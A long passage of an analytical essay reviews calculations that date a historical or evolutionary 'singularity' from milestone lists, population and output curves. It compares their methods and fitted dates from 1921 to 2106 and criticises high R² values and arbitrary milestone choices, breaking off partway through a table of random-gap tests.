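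Korotayev found that only Panov, not Snooks or Kurzweil, had extrapolated a date from milestones. Panov's date was 2004, nearly half a century earlier than the one Nazaretyan reported.

Kurzweil's 2045 is close to mid-century, but he derived it from the price of computing. Panov later dated the singularity more loosely, to the first half of the century. This is the best support for Nazaretyan's reading, although Panov's fitted date did not change. Panov also chose his milestones using criteria from Nazaretyan's theory, so his list is poor independent evidence for that theory.

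The seven revolutions in the table do not give a mid-century date either. The gaps between the midpoints of their date ranges are about 1.8 million, 27,000, 5,000, 3,000, 2,300 and 150 years. Each gap is shorter than the one before, as Nazaretyan expected, but the acceleration factors vary widely, at 67, 5.4, 1.7, 1.3 and 15. Their geometric mean is 6.6, which gives a singularity in 1977 in the shortcut formula. Panov's factor of 2.67 would give 2040, but that factor comes from a list with twelve milestones over the same span.

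Nazaretyan's second argument for a mid-century turning point came from genetics. Modern medicine saves children who would once have died, and they pass on harmful mutations. He wrote that a linear extrapolation showed this could irreversibly affect human brains by about 2050. He gave no rate for the decline. In most of the world, child mortality fell steeply only in the twentieth century, which leaves just a few generations for such damage to build up.

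### Three ways out of the polyfurcation

A bifurcation is a point at which a system can take one of two paths. Nazaretyan called the coming turning point a polyfurcation because he saw more than two possible paths. He grouped the possible futures under three "attractors", meaning states towards which a system tends.

In the simple attractor, civilisation breaks down, then the biosphere, and the Earth ends up as lifeless as the Moon. In *Середина XXI века*, Nazaretyan (2013) names wars with cheap new weapons, ecological catastrophe and the biological degeneration of humanity as possible routes. He later estimated that the process could take anywhere from days to millennia. It might begin with a slide back towards medieval conditions that most people would hardly notice.

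In the horizontal attractor, society stays at its peak of complexity, perhaps because people move their main activities into virtual reality. Nazaretyan compared this to the "bright communist tomorrow" of Soviet promises. He expected it to eventually end in decline as well.

In the vertical attractor, intelligence would expand from the planet into the cosmos, a change as great as the origin of life. It would by then probably be a merger of people and machines, and would begin to influence the universe on a large scale. Very few civilisations would get this far, which Nazaretyan offered as a reason why astronomers have found no sign of others.

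The term "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, but Nazaretyan did not derive his three attractors from equations. They cover decline, standstill and progress, so almost any future would fit one of them. The testable part of the forecast is the claim that humanity's course will be settled this century, and that claim relied on the three calculations.

Nazaretyan grew more pessimistic over time. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century, and Nazaretyan roughly agreed at the time. He became more hopeful in the following decade because violence killed only about 500,000 people a year out of nearly seven billion, fewer than suicide did. From 2011 he thought the situation was getting worse. Politicians and the public seemed to want what he called "small victorious wars", a mood he had described in societies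 shortly before earlier crises. New weapons were also becoming cheap enough for small groups to acquire.

His remedy was to unite people around a common cause instead of a common enemy. Tribes, nations and religions have usually held together by opposing outsiders, and he thought that modern technology had made this habit suicidal. He cited psychological experiments and the international agreements on nuclear weapons in the 1960s as evidence that people could do without an enemy. He admitted that there was little experience of whole populations thinking this way.

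In the 2013 article he also dismissed fears of a war between people and intelligent machines. He argued that intelligence and morality had developed together, because power without restraint destroys those who hold it, and that a mind would not forget this lesson when it moved from brains to machines. This argument is less reassuring than he supposed, because by his own account many societies failed to learn the lesson and did enormous damage before they collapsed.

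### The argument without the date

Nazaretyan warns that catastrophe becomes more likely if destructive power grows faster than restraint. This warning does not depend on the mid-century date or on a singularity, and it would apply equally in 1962 or 2150. Judging whether the danger is especially great now requires ordinary evidence about weapons and politics. On that evidence, some of his concerns are serious, such as the spread of cheap means of mass killing.

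His main statistical evidence for the balance is the "Bloodshed Ratio", the number of people killed in wars, political repression and everyday violence during a century, divided by the population. He calculated the population by adding together the numbers of people alive at the beginning, middle and end of the century. In the 2009 article he put war deaths at 100 to 120 million out of 10.1 billion people in the twentieth century, about 1 per cent, and at 35 million out of 3 billion in the nineteenth, roughly the same share. Because weapons had become vastly more powerful, he reasoned that some cultural restraint must have compensated.

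These totals are uncertain, and whether war became more or less deadly from the nineteenth century to the twentieth depends largely on the estimates for China. His own method gives a nineteenth-century population of about 3.8 billion, which lowers that century's share of war deaths to 0.9 per cent, slightly below the twentieth century's. But in 2017 he cited Chinese historians who put the deaths in the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone at 60 to 100 million, which would raise the nineteenth-century share to at least 1.6 per cent.

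The longer comparison, with prehistory, would support Nazaretyan's argument more strongly if it held up. He cited a finding that only the Soviet Union lost a larger share of its people in the Second World War than Australian Aboriginal groups usually lost in their own wars. Anthropologists still disagree about how violent early hunter-gatherers were. Statisticians disagree about the period since 1945 because a few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so several calm decades may be luck.

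Nazaretyan also used case studies. In one, a group of Mountain Khmer hunters obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. They wiped out the local game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. The case illustrates what can happen when people acquire weapons without the customs to control them, though the war around them may also have contributed.

Nazaretyan's example of iron weapons involves far more people. Bronze was expensive, so rulers fielded small professional armies. Cheap iron let them arm most of the male population, and battles became so bloody that, in his account, advanced states could not have gone on as before. The Axial Age thinkers, from the Hebrew prophets to Confucius, then changed what people admired in a ruler. When Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BC, he announced that he had come to protect its people and gods from their own bad king. But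 iron had spread through the Near East several centuries earlier, and Assyria prospered for much of that time by terrorising its neighbours. In China, armies still fought mainly with bronze in Confucius's lifetime, so the new ethics there came before the iron weapons that he says made them necessary.

The main objection to the law is that Nazaretyan had no measure of restraint apart from the outcome, so he could only infer whether a society had enough restraint from whether it survived. Panov gives Hitler's Germany as an example of a society that upset the balance and collapsed. Stalin's Soviet Union also killed millions of its own citizens, yet it won the war against Germany and lasted another 46 years. The problem is even clearer with the Neanderthals. Nazaretyan wrote that "we have to assume" their culture was in deep crisis when modern humans replaced them, although he conceded that the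 nature of this crisis was unclear.

He acknowledged much of this. In 2009 he called the law's universality hypothetical and said its functions and indices were still under consideration. He proposed estimating R from the complexity of a society's organisation, its culture and its members' thinking. Researchers could score all three before a crisis, which would allow a real test if complexity is a fair measure of restraint. Nazi Germany, with its elaborate bureaucracy and educated population, suggests that it may not be.

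## Derivations that give other dates

Nazaretyan described the calculations he relied on as nearly unanimous. Other authors applied similar arithmetic to other data and got dates from 1921 to 2106. One curve fitted to the fossil record goes to infinity about 30 million years from now.

### Technological phases since 40,000 years ago

*The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022) derives two dates, 88 years apart, from versions of the same list. Korotayev also found the dates 2027 and 2029 in the milestone lists of Panov and Modis. The 2022 list comes from a theory of "production principles", which divides the last 40,000 years into four ways of making a living: hunting and gathering, crafts and farming, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" way that began in the 1950s.

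Each of the four kinds of production goes through the same six phases. It appears in a few places, spreads, takes on its advanced form, reaches most regions, dominates the world, and finally produces the first elements of its successor. For trade and industry, the first phase covers the navigation, watermills and early machines of 1430–1600. The next five cover, in order, Dutch shipbuilding, the steam engine, the railways, electricity and the assembly line, and the first computers. The table gives the length of each phase in years, with asterisks for forecasts.

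| Production principle | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 38,000 BC | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Craft-agrarian | 8000 BC | 2,700 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 630 | 9,430 |
| Trade-industrial | 1430 | 170 | 130 | 100 | 60 | 39 | 26 | 525 |
| Scientific-cybernetic | 1955 | 40 | 35* | 25* | 15* | 10* | 10* | 135* |

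The authors count the start of each phase as a milestone. For the 19 completed phases, the best curve for the macrodevelopment rate was

rate = 1.55/(2018 − t)^0.9

The curve accounts for 98 per cent of the variation and gives a singularity date of 2018, which had already passed when an earlier version of the article came out in 2020. The authors took the date as a sign that technology would stop following the curve, and pointed to a slowdown in recent decades.

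For the second calculation they added four forecast phase lengths. In the three finished cycles, the first phase had taken between 29 and 33 per cent of the total, and the other phases had also kept roughly constant shares. The first scientific-cybernetic phase lasted 40 years, so they expected the whole cycle to last about 135. The new fit was

rate = 3.32/(2106 − t)^0.98

The difference comes entirely from the forecast phases. A curve that goes to infinity in 2018 has no values after that year, so t* must be later than 2070 once the list includes phases that begin in 2030, 2055 and 2070. On the extended list, each phase is on average 1.37 times as long as the next, and the last gap is ten years, so the shortcut formula gives 2080 + 10/0.37, or 2107.

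The authors regard 2106 as their main result, and use 2018 to show that their method agrees with those of Kurzweil, Modis and Panov. But the added points are not evidence that technology will follow a hyperbola until 2106, because the authors calculated them by assuming that the present cycle will speed up as the earlier ones did.

The observed phases do not firmly support 2018 either. With t* set to 2106, a fit to the same 19 phases accounts for 97.0 per cent of the variation, against 97.6 per cent for 2018, and the exponent becomes 1.00. One reason is that the phases get steadily shorter only within each cycle. The first farming phase is nearly twice as long as the last hunting phase, and the phase that began in 1955 is longer than the one before it, but between farming and industry the length drops from 630 years to 170.

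Such jumps matter a lot in a finely divided list. With an α of 1.36, the average for the observed phases, t* falls almost three gaps after the last milestone, compared with half a gap for an α of 3. The shortcut formula gives 2017 for a list that stops in 1955. Adding only the 1995 milestone, without any forecasts, moves the date to 2106.

The article also attributes the expected rise and fall to the ageing of the world's population. From the 2030s, more old people should mean more demand for medicine, more pension money to invest and a shortage of workers that encourages automation. Towards the end of the century, ageing should slow progress, because older people want fewer new things and the population stops growing. This is a reasonable argument for an eventual slowdown, but it does not supply the year. The article also forecast relatively slow progress until the mid-2030s or early 2040s,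 which recent advances in AI make doubtful.

### Square roots, world output and a fixed ratio

The American historian Henry Adams calculated a date long before any of these authors, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay written in 1909 and published in 1919, after his death. He supposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous phase. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 and a half years and an "ethereal" phase about four. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would take 20 years and four and a half, and the limit would come in 2025.

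The rule gives different dates in different units, which makes the second date's closeness to the modern ones less impressive than it looks. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, so the next phase would last 60 months, or five years, and the one after that less than eight months. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Repeated square roots also approach one rather than zero, so if the sequence in years continued, phases of about a year each would follow one another forever and there would be no singularity.

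The political scientist Rein Taagepera published the paper *Crisis Around 2005 A.D.?* in 1976. In his model, as in Kremer's later one, population and technology speed up each other's growth. Korotayev and two colleagues found in 2006 that world economic output also gives 2005, because output between AD 1 and 1973 followed a constant divided by the square of the time remaining before that year.

That result fits poorly with the population date of November 2026. If output per person rises in proportion to population, total output rises with the square of population. Both curves should then go to infinity on the same day, but the fitted dates are 21 years apart.

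Korotayev also reports a date of 1981, which Sergey Grinchenko published in 2001. Each of Grinchenko's stages of evolution is shorter than the one before by a factor of about 15.15 (e to the power e). Recent stages begin in about 1446, 1946 and 1979, which he matched with printing, computers and telecommunications. Because 1981 had already passed, he interpreted the years after it as a period of slowing evolution.

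### Adding waves to the curve

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) revisited von Foerster's subject using population data from year 0 to 1998. They fitted a plain power law, which gave a date of 2078 and an exponent of 1.9 instead of 1. They did not trust this date because the data scattered too much around the curve to determine t* reliably.

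They therefore added a wave to the curve, proportional to

(t* − t)^β cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)

The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so each wave is shorter than the last by a constant factor, here about 2.8. Physicists call this pattern log-periodic. The best fit gave 2056 and another gave 2079. To test the result, Johansen and Sornette repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most with one to three points missing from either end. Seven versions gave 2052, give or take ten years.

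The eighth, which stopped in 1970, did not agree. This exception is worrying because population growth began to slow around 1970, and a singularity should show most clearly in the years before that. The wave reduced the typical error to a quarter but added three constants to a fit with few data points. Both this study and von Foerster's used world population, yet their stated ranges, 2042–2062 and 2021–2032, do not overlap. For 2026, the best fit gives about 15 billion people, nearly twice the actual number.

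Johansen and Sornette found support in the Dow Jones share index, which they traced back to 1790. Their best fit gave 2053, but they had discarded most of the fits because the constants looked unreasonable, and kept five. The chosen curve predicted an index of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, slightly later than predicted, but in 2026 it was still far below 100,000.

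### Evolutionary trees and economic crises

The French palaeontologist Chaline, the astrophysicist Nottale and the economist Grou reached Panov's rule by a different route in *L'arbre de la vie a-t-il une structure fractale ?* (1999). They compared evolution to a tree whose branches keep dividing. If each branch is shorter than its parent by a constant factor, and lengths are measured in time, branching ends at a definite date. Their equation differs from Panov's only in its symbols, and it appeared six years before his English paper.

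They calculated a separate convergence date for each lineage. The date for the main line, from the origin of life to the first primates, is 15 million years ago, with a margin of error from 35 million years ago to 25 million years from now. The date is about 2.25 million years from now for primates, 12 million years from now for rodents, and 139 million years ago for sauropod dinosaurs. Sauropods produced no new major groups after about 156 million years ago but survived until 65 million years ago, so the authors interpret the convergence date as the end of a lineage's capacity to evolve rather than its extinction.

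The primate result is the most relevant to the dates near 2030 because it includes human evolution. Its seven milestones run from the first primate to modern humans, and the next is due in about 800,000 years. Panov's list covers the last part of the same history but adds stone tools, farming and industry, and it converges on the present. The singularity date for humanity therefore depends on whether the milestones are anatomical or cultural.

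Chaline and colleagues tried to choose events by physical criteria, such as the appearance of cell nuclei or a skeleton, but much still depended on judgement. A slightly different choice of peaks in the rodent record moved the date from 12 million to 35 million years in the future. The North American horses fitted the pattern only if three events were missing from the record between six and two million years ago.

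The same three authors later applied the rule to 14 economic crises, from 6500 BC to 1975, each in a civilisation or country dominant at the time. Four of the last five crises are British and the other is American. Johansen and Sornette report that the crises converge on 2080, give or take 30 years, with an acceleration factor of 1.32. At that factor, the time remaining before 2080 falls from 8,580 years to 105 in about 16 steps. The list has only 13 gaps, so this fit too presumably allows for about three missing events.

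*Is the evolution of jazz described by a log periodic law?* fits the same rule to jazz styles from archaic jazz to swing and finds a critical time in the mid-1950s, the era of cool jazz. Jazz continued after that, and the study describes a slowdown as African and South American influences grew.

### A biological singularity 30 million years away

Malkov (2020), in *О сингулярности в биологической и социальной эволюции*, quotes a curve that Alexander Markov and Korotayev fitted to the diversity of fossil organisms over the past 550 million years:

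N = 434,635/(30 − t)

N is the number of taxa (groups of related organisms), and t is the time in millions of years, with the present as zero and the past negative. The curve rises from about 750 taxa at the start to 14,500 today, and goes to infinity 30 million years from now. It accounts for 95 per cent of the variation, while an exponential curve accounts for 67 per cent.

Malkov attributes the growth to feedback between species. Plants build soil and release oxygen, which creates habitats for other organisms, and these change the environment for still more. The number of new species therefore depends on interactions among existing ones, much as population growth under the square law depends on interactions among people.

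This is hard to reconcile with a single law of biology and history. Grinin and colleagues cite Markov and Korotayev's work among their reasons for expecting one hyperbola to describe four billion years of evolution. The fossil curve has the same form as the curves for human history, but its t* is 30 million years later. Moving t* to 2030 without changing the other constant would require about 100 billion taxa to be alive now. Malkov concludes that the growth of biological diversity is not connected with human evolution.

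Korotayev could fairly reply that the number of taxa and the pace of milestones are different quantities and need not become infinite at the same time. But biology then gives no separate support for a date near 2030. The early milestones on a combined list barely affect the date t*, which comes almost entirely from human history.

### The spread of dates

Some dates in the table mark a peak or a threshold instead of a point where a curve goes to infinity. An empty last column means that no margin of error is known.

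| Date | Source | Published | Data | Method | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Adams | 1919 (written 1909) | Phases of thought, 1600–1900 | Square roots | |
| 1981 | Grinchenko | 2001 | Stages of evolution | Fixed ratio of 15.15 | |
| 1990 | Modis | 2002 | 28 milestones | Peak of logistic curve | |
| 2004 | Panov | 2005 | 19 milestones | Geometric sequence | ±15 years |
| 2005 | Taagepera | 1976 | Population and technology | Feedback model | |
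| 2005 | Korotayev and two colleagues | 2006 | World output | Squared hyperbola | |
| 2007 | Kapitza | 1996 | World population | Year of fastest growth | |
| 2015 | Panov | 2005 | 20 milestones | Geometric sequence | ±15 years |
| 2018 | Grinin and colleagues | 2020 | 19 technological phases | Power law | |
| 2025 | Adams | 1919 (written 1909) | Phases of thought, 1600–2000 | Square roots | |
| 2025 | Modis | 2002 | 28 milestones | Sum of shrinking gaps | |
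| 2026 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population | Power law | ±5.5 years |
| 2027 | Korotayev | 2018 | Panov series | Power law | |
| 2029 | Korotayev | 2018 | Modis–Kurzweil series | Power law | |
| 2045 | Kurzweil | 2005 | Price of computing | Chosen threshold | |
| 2052 | Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | World population | Power law with waves | ±10 years |
| 2064 | Probably Panov | 2008 | Human history alone | Geometric sequence | |
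| 2080 | Nottale, Chaline and Grou | 2000 | 14 economic crises | Geometric sequence | ±30 years |
| 2106 | Grinin and colleagues | 2020 | Phases, including four forecasts | Power law | |
| 2.25 million years ahead | Chaline and colleagues | 1999 | Primate evolution | Geometric sequence | ±0.8 million years |
| 12 million years ahead | Chaline and colleagues | 1999 | Rodent evolution | Geometric sequence | ±6 million years |
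| 30 million years ahead | Markov and Korotayev | 2008 | Fossil diversity | Hyperbola | |

Even without Adams and the biological lineages, the dates span 125 years. Three cluster between 2026 and 2029, and another three cluster in 2004 and 2005. The earlier cluster is slightly tighter and draws on equally varied data, namely milestones, a population model and economic output. Both clusters include a date derived from Panov's list, from which Panov got 2004 and Korotayev got 2027. Only five of the calendar dates have a stated margin of error, and 2030 lies within two of those ranges, at the very edge of one.

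## Korotayev's reanalysis of the two milestone series

Andrey Korotayev applied the same method to Panov's and Modis's lists of milestones and calculated singularity dates of 2027 and 2029. He had serious doubts when he first saw their results, and he still objects to how they described, chose and dated their milestones. He began to take their work seriously only after he fitted the same kind of curve to both lists and got almost the same equation. Much of his case therefore depends on how well the curves fit and how similar they are.

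### From gaps to a date

Korotayev found another of Kurzweil's charts more convincing, but he could not trace its data, so he used the Modis–Kurzweil series. For Panov's series, he used the Russian list, which ends in 1991.

His method assigns each milestone two numbers, the macrodevelopment rate and the years remaining until t*. Panov's second industrial revolution, for example, falls in about 1835 and the next milestone in 1950. The gap is 115 years, so the rate is 1/115, or 0.0087 milestones per year. If t* is 2027, 192 years remained until t* in 1835. The last milestone on a list has no gap after it and therefore no rate, which leaves 26 pairs for the Modis–Kurzweil series and 19 for Panov's.

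Korotayev then fitted a power law to the pairs by least squares and chose the t* that gave the closest fit. The published constants match a straight-line fit to the logarithms:

log y = log C − β log(t* − t)

Here y is the rate in year t. The results were:

| Series | Best-fitting curve | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 |

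R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so both curves leave only about a thousandth unexplained. The number of milestones per year is roughly 2 divided by the years left before the singularity date, so the gap between milestones is about half of the time left. This gives one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around AD 29, and one per billion years two billion years ago.

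Korotayev also fitted an exponential curve to the Modis–Kurzweil pairs and got an R² of only 0.28. This is good evidence against a single exponential in time, but much weaker evidence for a singularity date of 2029, because hyperbolas with quite different end dates fit almost equally well.

### Why Panov's list gave 2004 and then 2027

Panov compared the date of each milestone with its number on the list. Korotayev instead compared the gap between each milestone and the next with the time remaining until the singularity when that gap began.

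The difference matters because Panov's recent milestones are earlier than their positions in the series would predict. With t* at 2004, a straight line through his 19 points puts milestone 15, the start of the Middle Ages, about 950 years before the singularity, or around 1050. Panov dates it to 500. The next three milestones are also early, though by less. An earlier t* shortens the time remaining at all four and brings them closer to the line, so Panov's method tends to give an early date. In Korotayev's method, an early milestone affects only its own time remaining and the gaps on either side of it.

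The exponent also accounts for part of the difference. Korotayev let it vary during the fit, then rounded it to 1 because the fitted values, 1.003 and 1.01, were so close to 1 (as they must be if the gaps shrink evenly). For Panov's list, rounding the exponent without refitting the curve has some effect. Four billion raised to the power 0.01 is 1.25, while 77 raised to that power is 1.04, so the extra hundredth changes the early part of the curve much more than the end, and the other constants adjust to compensate. Fixing the exponent at 1 before fitting gives a constant of about 1.65 and a t* of about 2018. The same change moves the Modis–Kurzweil date by only about a year.

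Panov's milestones thus give a range of dates, depending on the method:

| Method | t* |
|---|---|
| Dates against numbers, list ending in 1950 | about 1988 |
| Dates against numbers, list ending in 1991 | about 2006 |
| Rates against time remaining, exponent fixed at 1 | about 2018 |
| Rates against time remaining, exponent free | 2027 |

The first two rows are equally weighted fits to the English dates, which differ slightly from the Russian ones. Panov's own published result was 2004. Korotayev's method is reasonable, but the history of life gives no reason to prefer it to Panov's.

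### How much the last gap decides

With an exponent of 1, the formula can be turned around so that every gap gives its own estimate of the singularity date:

t* = date of milestone + C × gap

The gap from 1950 to 1991 is 41 years. Multiplying it by 1.886 gives 77 years, and 1950 + 77 is 2027, exactly the published date. Earlier gaps on Panov's list give very different answers:

| Milestone | Gap to next (years) | Gap × 1.886 | Implied t* |
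|---|---|---|---|
| 650 BC | 1,165 | 2,197 | about 1550 |
| AD 515 | 985 | 1,858 | 2373 |
| 1500 | 335 | 632 | 2132 |
| 1835 | 115 | 217 | 2052 |
| 1950 | 41 | 77 | 2027 |

These estimates differ by centuries, yet all five points lie close to the fitted curve. Moving t* by ten years changes the time from 1950 to t* by 13 per cent, but the time from AD 515 to t* by less than 1 per cent, so the most recent gap largely determines the date.

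That gap ends with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, the most doubtful milestone on Panov's list. Korotayev does not plot it as a point, but he needs it to calculate the rate for 1950. If the constant stays at 1.886, moving the final milestone by one year moves t* by almost two years. Replacing 1991 with the IBM personal computer of 1981 then gives 2008, and replacing it with the smartphone of 2007 gives 2057. If 1991 is left out, the last gap runs from 1835 to 1950, and refitting the whole curve gives about 2058. Leaving out 1991 therefore moves Korotayev's date about 30 years later, whereas it moved the date from Panov's method 18 years earlier.

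The last two gaps on the Modis–Kurzweil list imply different singularity dates. The 50-year gap after 1900 implies 2003, and the 45-year gap after 1950 implies 2042. The fitted date of 2029 balances these two gaps against the older ones. Modis has since added AI as a milestone dated 2023, and a new fit that includes it gives a singularity date of about 2048.

Beyond the end of the lists, both curves imply further milestones in about 2011, 2020 and 2024. AI could be one of these, but there are too few other events of comparable importance, as with Modis's exponential forecast. This mismatch is not a problem for Korotayev, who expects a slowdown, but it is a reason not to use the curves to forecast events near t*.

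### What an R² of 0.999 means

Panov's four milestones of 500, 1500, 1830 and 1950 show how loosely the data constrain t*. Each ratio in the table is the time remaining until t* at one milestone divided by the time remaining at the next. Under Panov's rule, these ratios should be equal.

| t* | 500 to 1500 | 1500 to 1830 | 1830 to 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.98 | 2.90 | 3.22 |
| 2027 | 2.90 | 2.68 | 2.56 |
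| 2045 | 2.83 | 2.53 | 2.26 |

None of the rows is perfectly even, but all are more regular than the rest of Panov's list, where the same ratio ranges from about 1.8 to 5.3. Someone who accepts that much variation elsewhere cannot use these numbers to rule out 2004 or 2045.

R² does not help choose between them. The next table gives R² when t* is fixed at a given year and the other two constants are refitted.

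| Series | 2004 | 2027 | 2045 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panov | 0.9989 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | 0.9989 | 0.9984 |

Small differences in the dates probably explain why the refit of Panov's list gives 0.9990 for 2027 instead of the published 0.9991. Even with the singularity set at 2100, the fit would leave less than 0.2% of the variation unexplained.

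As with Diakonoff's phases, the fit looks good because R² compares the scatter around the curve with the total spread of the data, which is very wide. On Panov's list the gaps shrink from 2.5 billion years to 41 years, a factor of about 60 million. With that much variation, a typical miss of 20 per cent has little effect on R², and so do some larger ones. For example, the curve implies about 390,000 years between *Homo erectus* and standardised stone tools, but the list has 250,000.

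Moving t* from 2027 to 2045 lengthens the time remaining by 23 per cent for the 1950 milestone, 9 per cent for 1835 and about 3 per cent for 1500. The change is close to 1 per cent or less for every earlier milestone. So only the 1950 milestone, one of 19 points, moves by as much as the typical miss, and small adjustments to the other constants offset part of that change.

The method also confines the points to a narrow band. A gap can never be longer than the time remaining, because the next milestone has to come before t*, and on both lists no gap is shorter than a third of the time remaining. The two therefore have to fall together, from billions of years to decades, which looks like a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot.

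In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) repeated the fits for 2027 and 2029 and applied the same approach to the universe after the Big Bang, where the rate of new phases falls with time. The Big Bang fit had an even higher R², 0.999996, which shows how much the arithmetic can contribute to a high R².

The table behind this result, in Korotayev's slides for a 2023 talk with the same title, dates each phase at its middle. The quark epoch, for instance, lasts from a trillionth to a hundred-thousandth of a second after the Big Bang. Its start is so close to zero that its length almost equals its end time, and its middle is at about half that time. The rate multiplied by the time since the Big Bang is therefore about 1/2.

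Any phase whose end time is at least ten times its start time gives a product between 0.5 and 0.61, whatever happens during it. Eleven of the 13 phases meet this condition, and the other two come close. Because the rates also span about 60 orders of magnitude, the fit was bound to look almost perfect. This R² therefore adds no evidence of a law of complexity, although the physics of the early universe is well established.

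The milestone lists are less extreme because their gaps are closer in size, and a sufficiently uneven list would fit worse. An R² of 0.999 shows that the gaps on both lists are roughly proportional to the time remaining until the singularity. It cannot resolve Korotayev's original doubts about how the milestones were chosen and dated, because large errors in either would hardly lower R².

### What a margin of error would require

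Korotayev gives no margin of error for 2027 or 2029. Calculating one requires estimating how far a gap may stray from the curve by chance, then finding every t* whose fit is not significantly worse than the best.

A simple calculation that treats the residuals as independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale gives a 95 per cent interval for the singularity date of about 2000 to about 2075 for both series. This range includes Panov's date of 2004, Kurzweil's 2045, and Johansen and Sornette's 2052.

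The misses are not independent, because moving a milestone lengthens the gap on one side and shortens the gap on the other. The calculation also takes the list as given. A better interval would come from varying each date within its margin of error and repeating the fit many times. It would also require lists from other people who applied the same criteria without knowing the result, since the choice of events is probably a larger source of error than the dates. For Panov's list, whether those people also ended with 1991 would matter most.

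Korotayev was cautious about the dates in a footnote, where he saw "a very high degree of coincidence" in their close agreement with each other and with von Foerster's. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev later relied on them much more heavily in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025). They put the probability of artificial general intelligence (human-level AI) by 2027–2029 "close to one", on the grounds that these years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity.

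The fits cannot support this conclusion, because an interval of about 75 years is too wide to single out a three-year window. Neither list includes a milestone after 1995, so they also can't be used to judge recent progress in AI. Human-level AI may well arrive by 2029, but the evidence for that has to come from AI research.

Revised dates would allow a better test than repeating the old fits. A 2026 chapter by Korotayev proposes a new division of human evolution into stages, based on recent research and marked by jumps in complexity. However, changing the early human milestones would do little to narrow the range for t*.

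### Fomin's link between milestones and population

Alexey Fomin offered a reason why milestone lists and world population should follow the same kind of curve. Korotayev reports that Fomin found that during human history the population grew by about the same factor, roughly 2.8, between one of Panov's milestones and the next. This is close to the acceleration factor α, the factor by which the gaps between milestones shrink. In a 2020 article in Russian on the same subject, Korotayev credits Kapitza with discovering the pattern in 1996.

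Suppose that the population N multiplies by α at every milestone. After n milestones,

N = kα^n

where k is a constant. Until about 1970, the population also roughly followed N = C/(2027 − t). Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives

n = [ln C − ln k − ln(2027 − t)]/ln α

The rate of milestones is the slope of n:

dn/dt = 1/[ln α × (2027 − t)]

So the rate of milestones is proportional to the population, and both go to infinity in the same year. This fits Kremer's model of population and invention. Many of the milestones since the start of farming are major advances in technology, so a connection is plausible.

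The equal factors are less informative than they seem. On the hyperbola, the population multiplies by α whenever the time remaining is divided by α. If the milestones divide the time remaining by a constant factor and have the same t* as the population, the population must grow by that factor from each milestone to the next, however many milestones the list contains. Korotayev found the same relationship in Grinin's list of technological phases, which has almost twice as many entries since farming and an α of about 1.65. The historical claim is that the two curves share a t*, which has to be shown from the data.

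The individual steps on Panov's list do not match well. The table uses population figures interpolated from Kremer's estimates, which Korotayev also used.

| From one milestone to the next | Population multiplies by | Gap shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Farming to cities | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Cities to Axial Age | 8 | 2.4 |
| Axial Age to Middle Ages | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Middle Ages to first industrial revolution | 2.2 | 2.9 |
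| First to second industrial revolution | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Second industrial revolution to information revolution | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Over the whole period, the population grew almost 600-fold and the rate of milestones about 120-fold. If the rate were proportional to the population, both would have grown by the same factor. The two growth factors have been closer since the Middle Ages, though the gaps between milestones shrank a little faster than the population grew.

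Korotayev reports a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of milestones. He calculated it on linear scales, where the values for 1835 and 1950 are far larger than the rest. The ancient values are all close to zero, so even a fivefold error in one of them barely changes the correlation.

Fomin's argument also assumes that the population grew hyperbolically throughout. The demographer Valentin Kononov, in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона*, found that the classic results for hyperbolic growth rest almost entirely on estimates for 1650–1970. In other periods, growth followed different laws and alternated with stagnation. Only two of Panov's milestones, those of 1835 and 1950, fall between 1650 and 1970.

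Malkov (2020), in *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution*, describes a similar pattern using mathematical models. A major innovation opens up new resources and sets off a burst of hyperbolic growth, which then slows until the next innovation. A population growing this way might still multiply by similar factors between milestones, but each burst would have its own end date, and the derivation above requires a single one.

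Fomin's mechanism cannot explain the first four billion years of either curve because there were no people then. Korotayev applies the link only to human history before the early 1970s, when hyperbolic population growth ended. The gap from 1950 to 1991, which largely determines the date of 2027, extends about two decades beyond the end of that growth.

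## Fits to random, counterfactual and shortened histories

Korotayev's fit to the Modis–Kurzweil series has an R² of 0.9989, which would mean little if invented lists fit about as well. Several Russian authors have tried such lists, using random numbers, alternative histories and the viewpoints of people who lived long before the internet.

### Random gaps

Tsirel made up four sequences of dates whose gaps shrink towards the present by irregular factors, and plotted the macrodevelopment rate of each against the time remaining.

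| Set | Ratios of neighbouring gaps | Geometric mean | Exponent | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 to 10.25 | 3.55 | close to 1 | excellent |
| 2 | 1.26 to 13.86 | 3.08 | close to 1 | excellent |
| 3 | Very uneven; some gaps lengthen towards the present | | very close to 1 | slightly worse |
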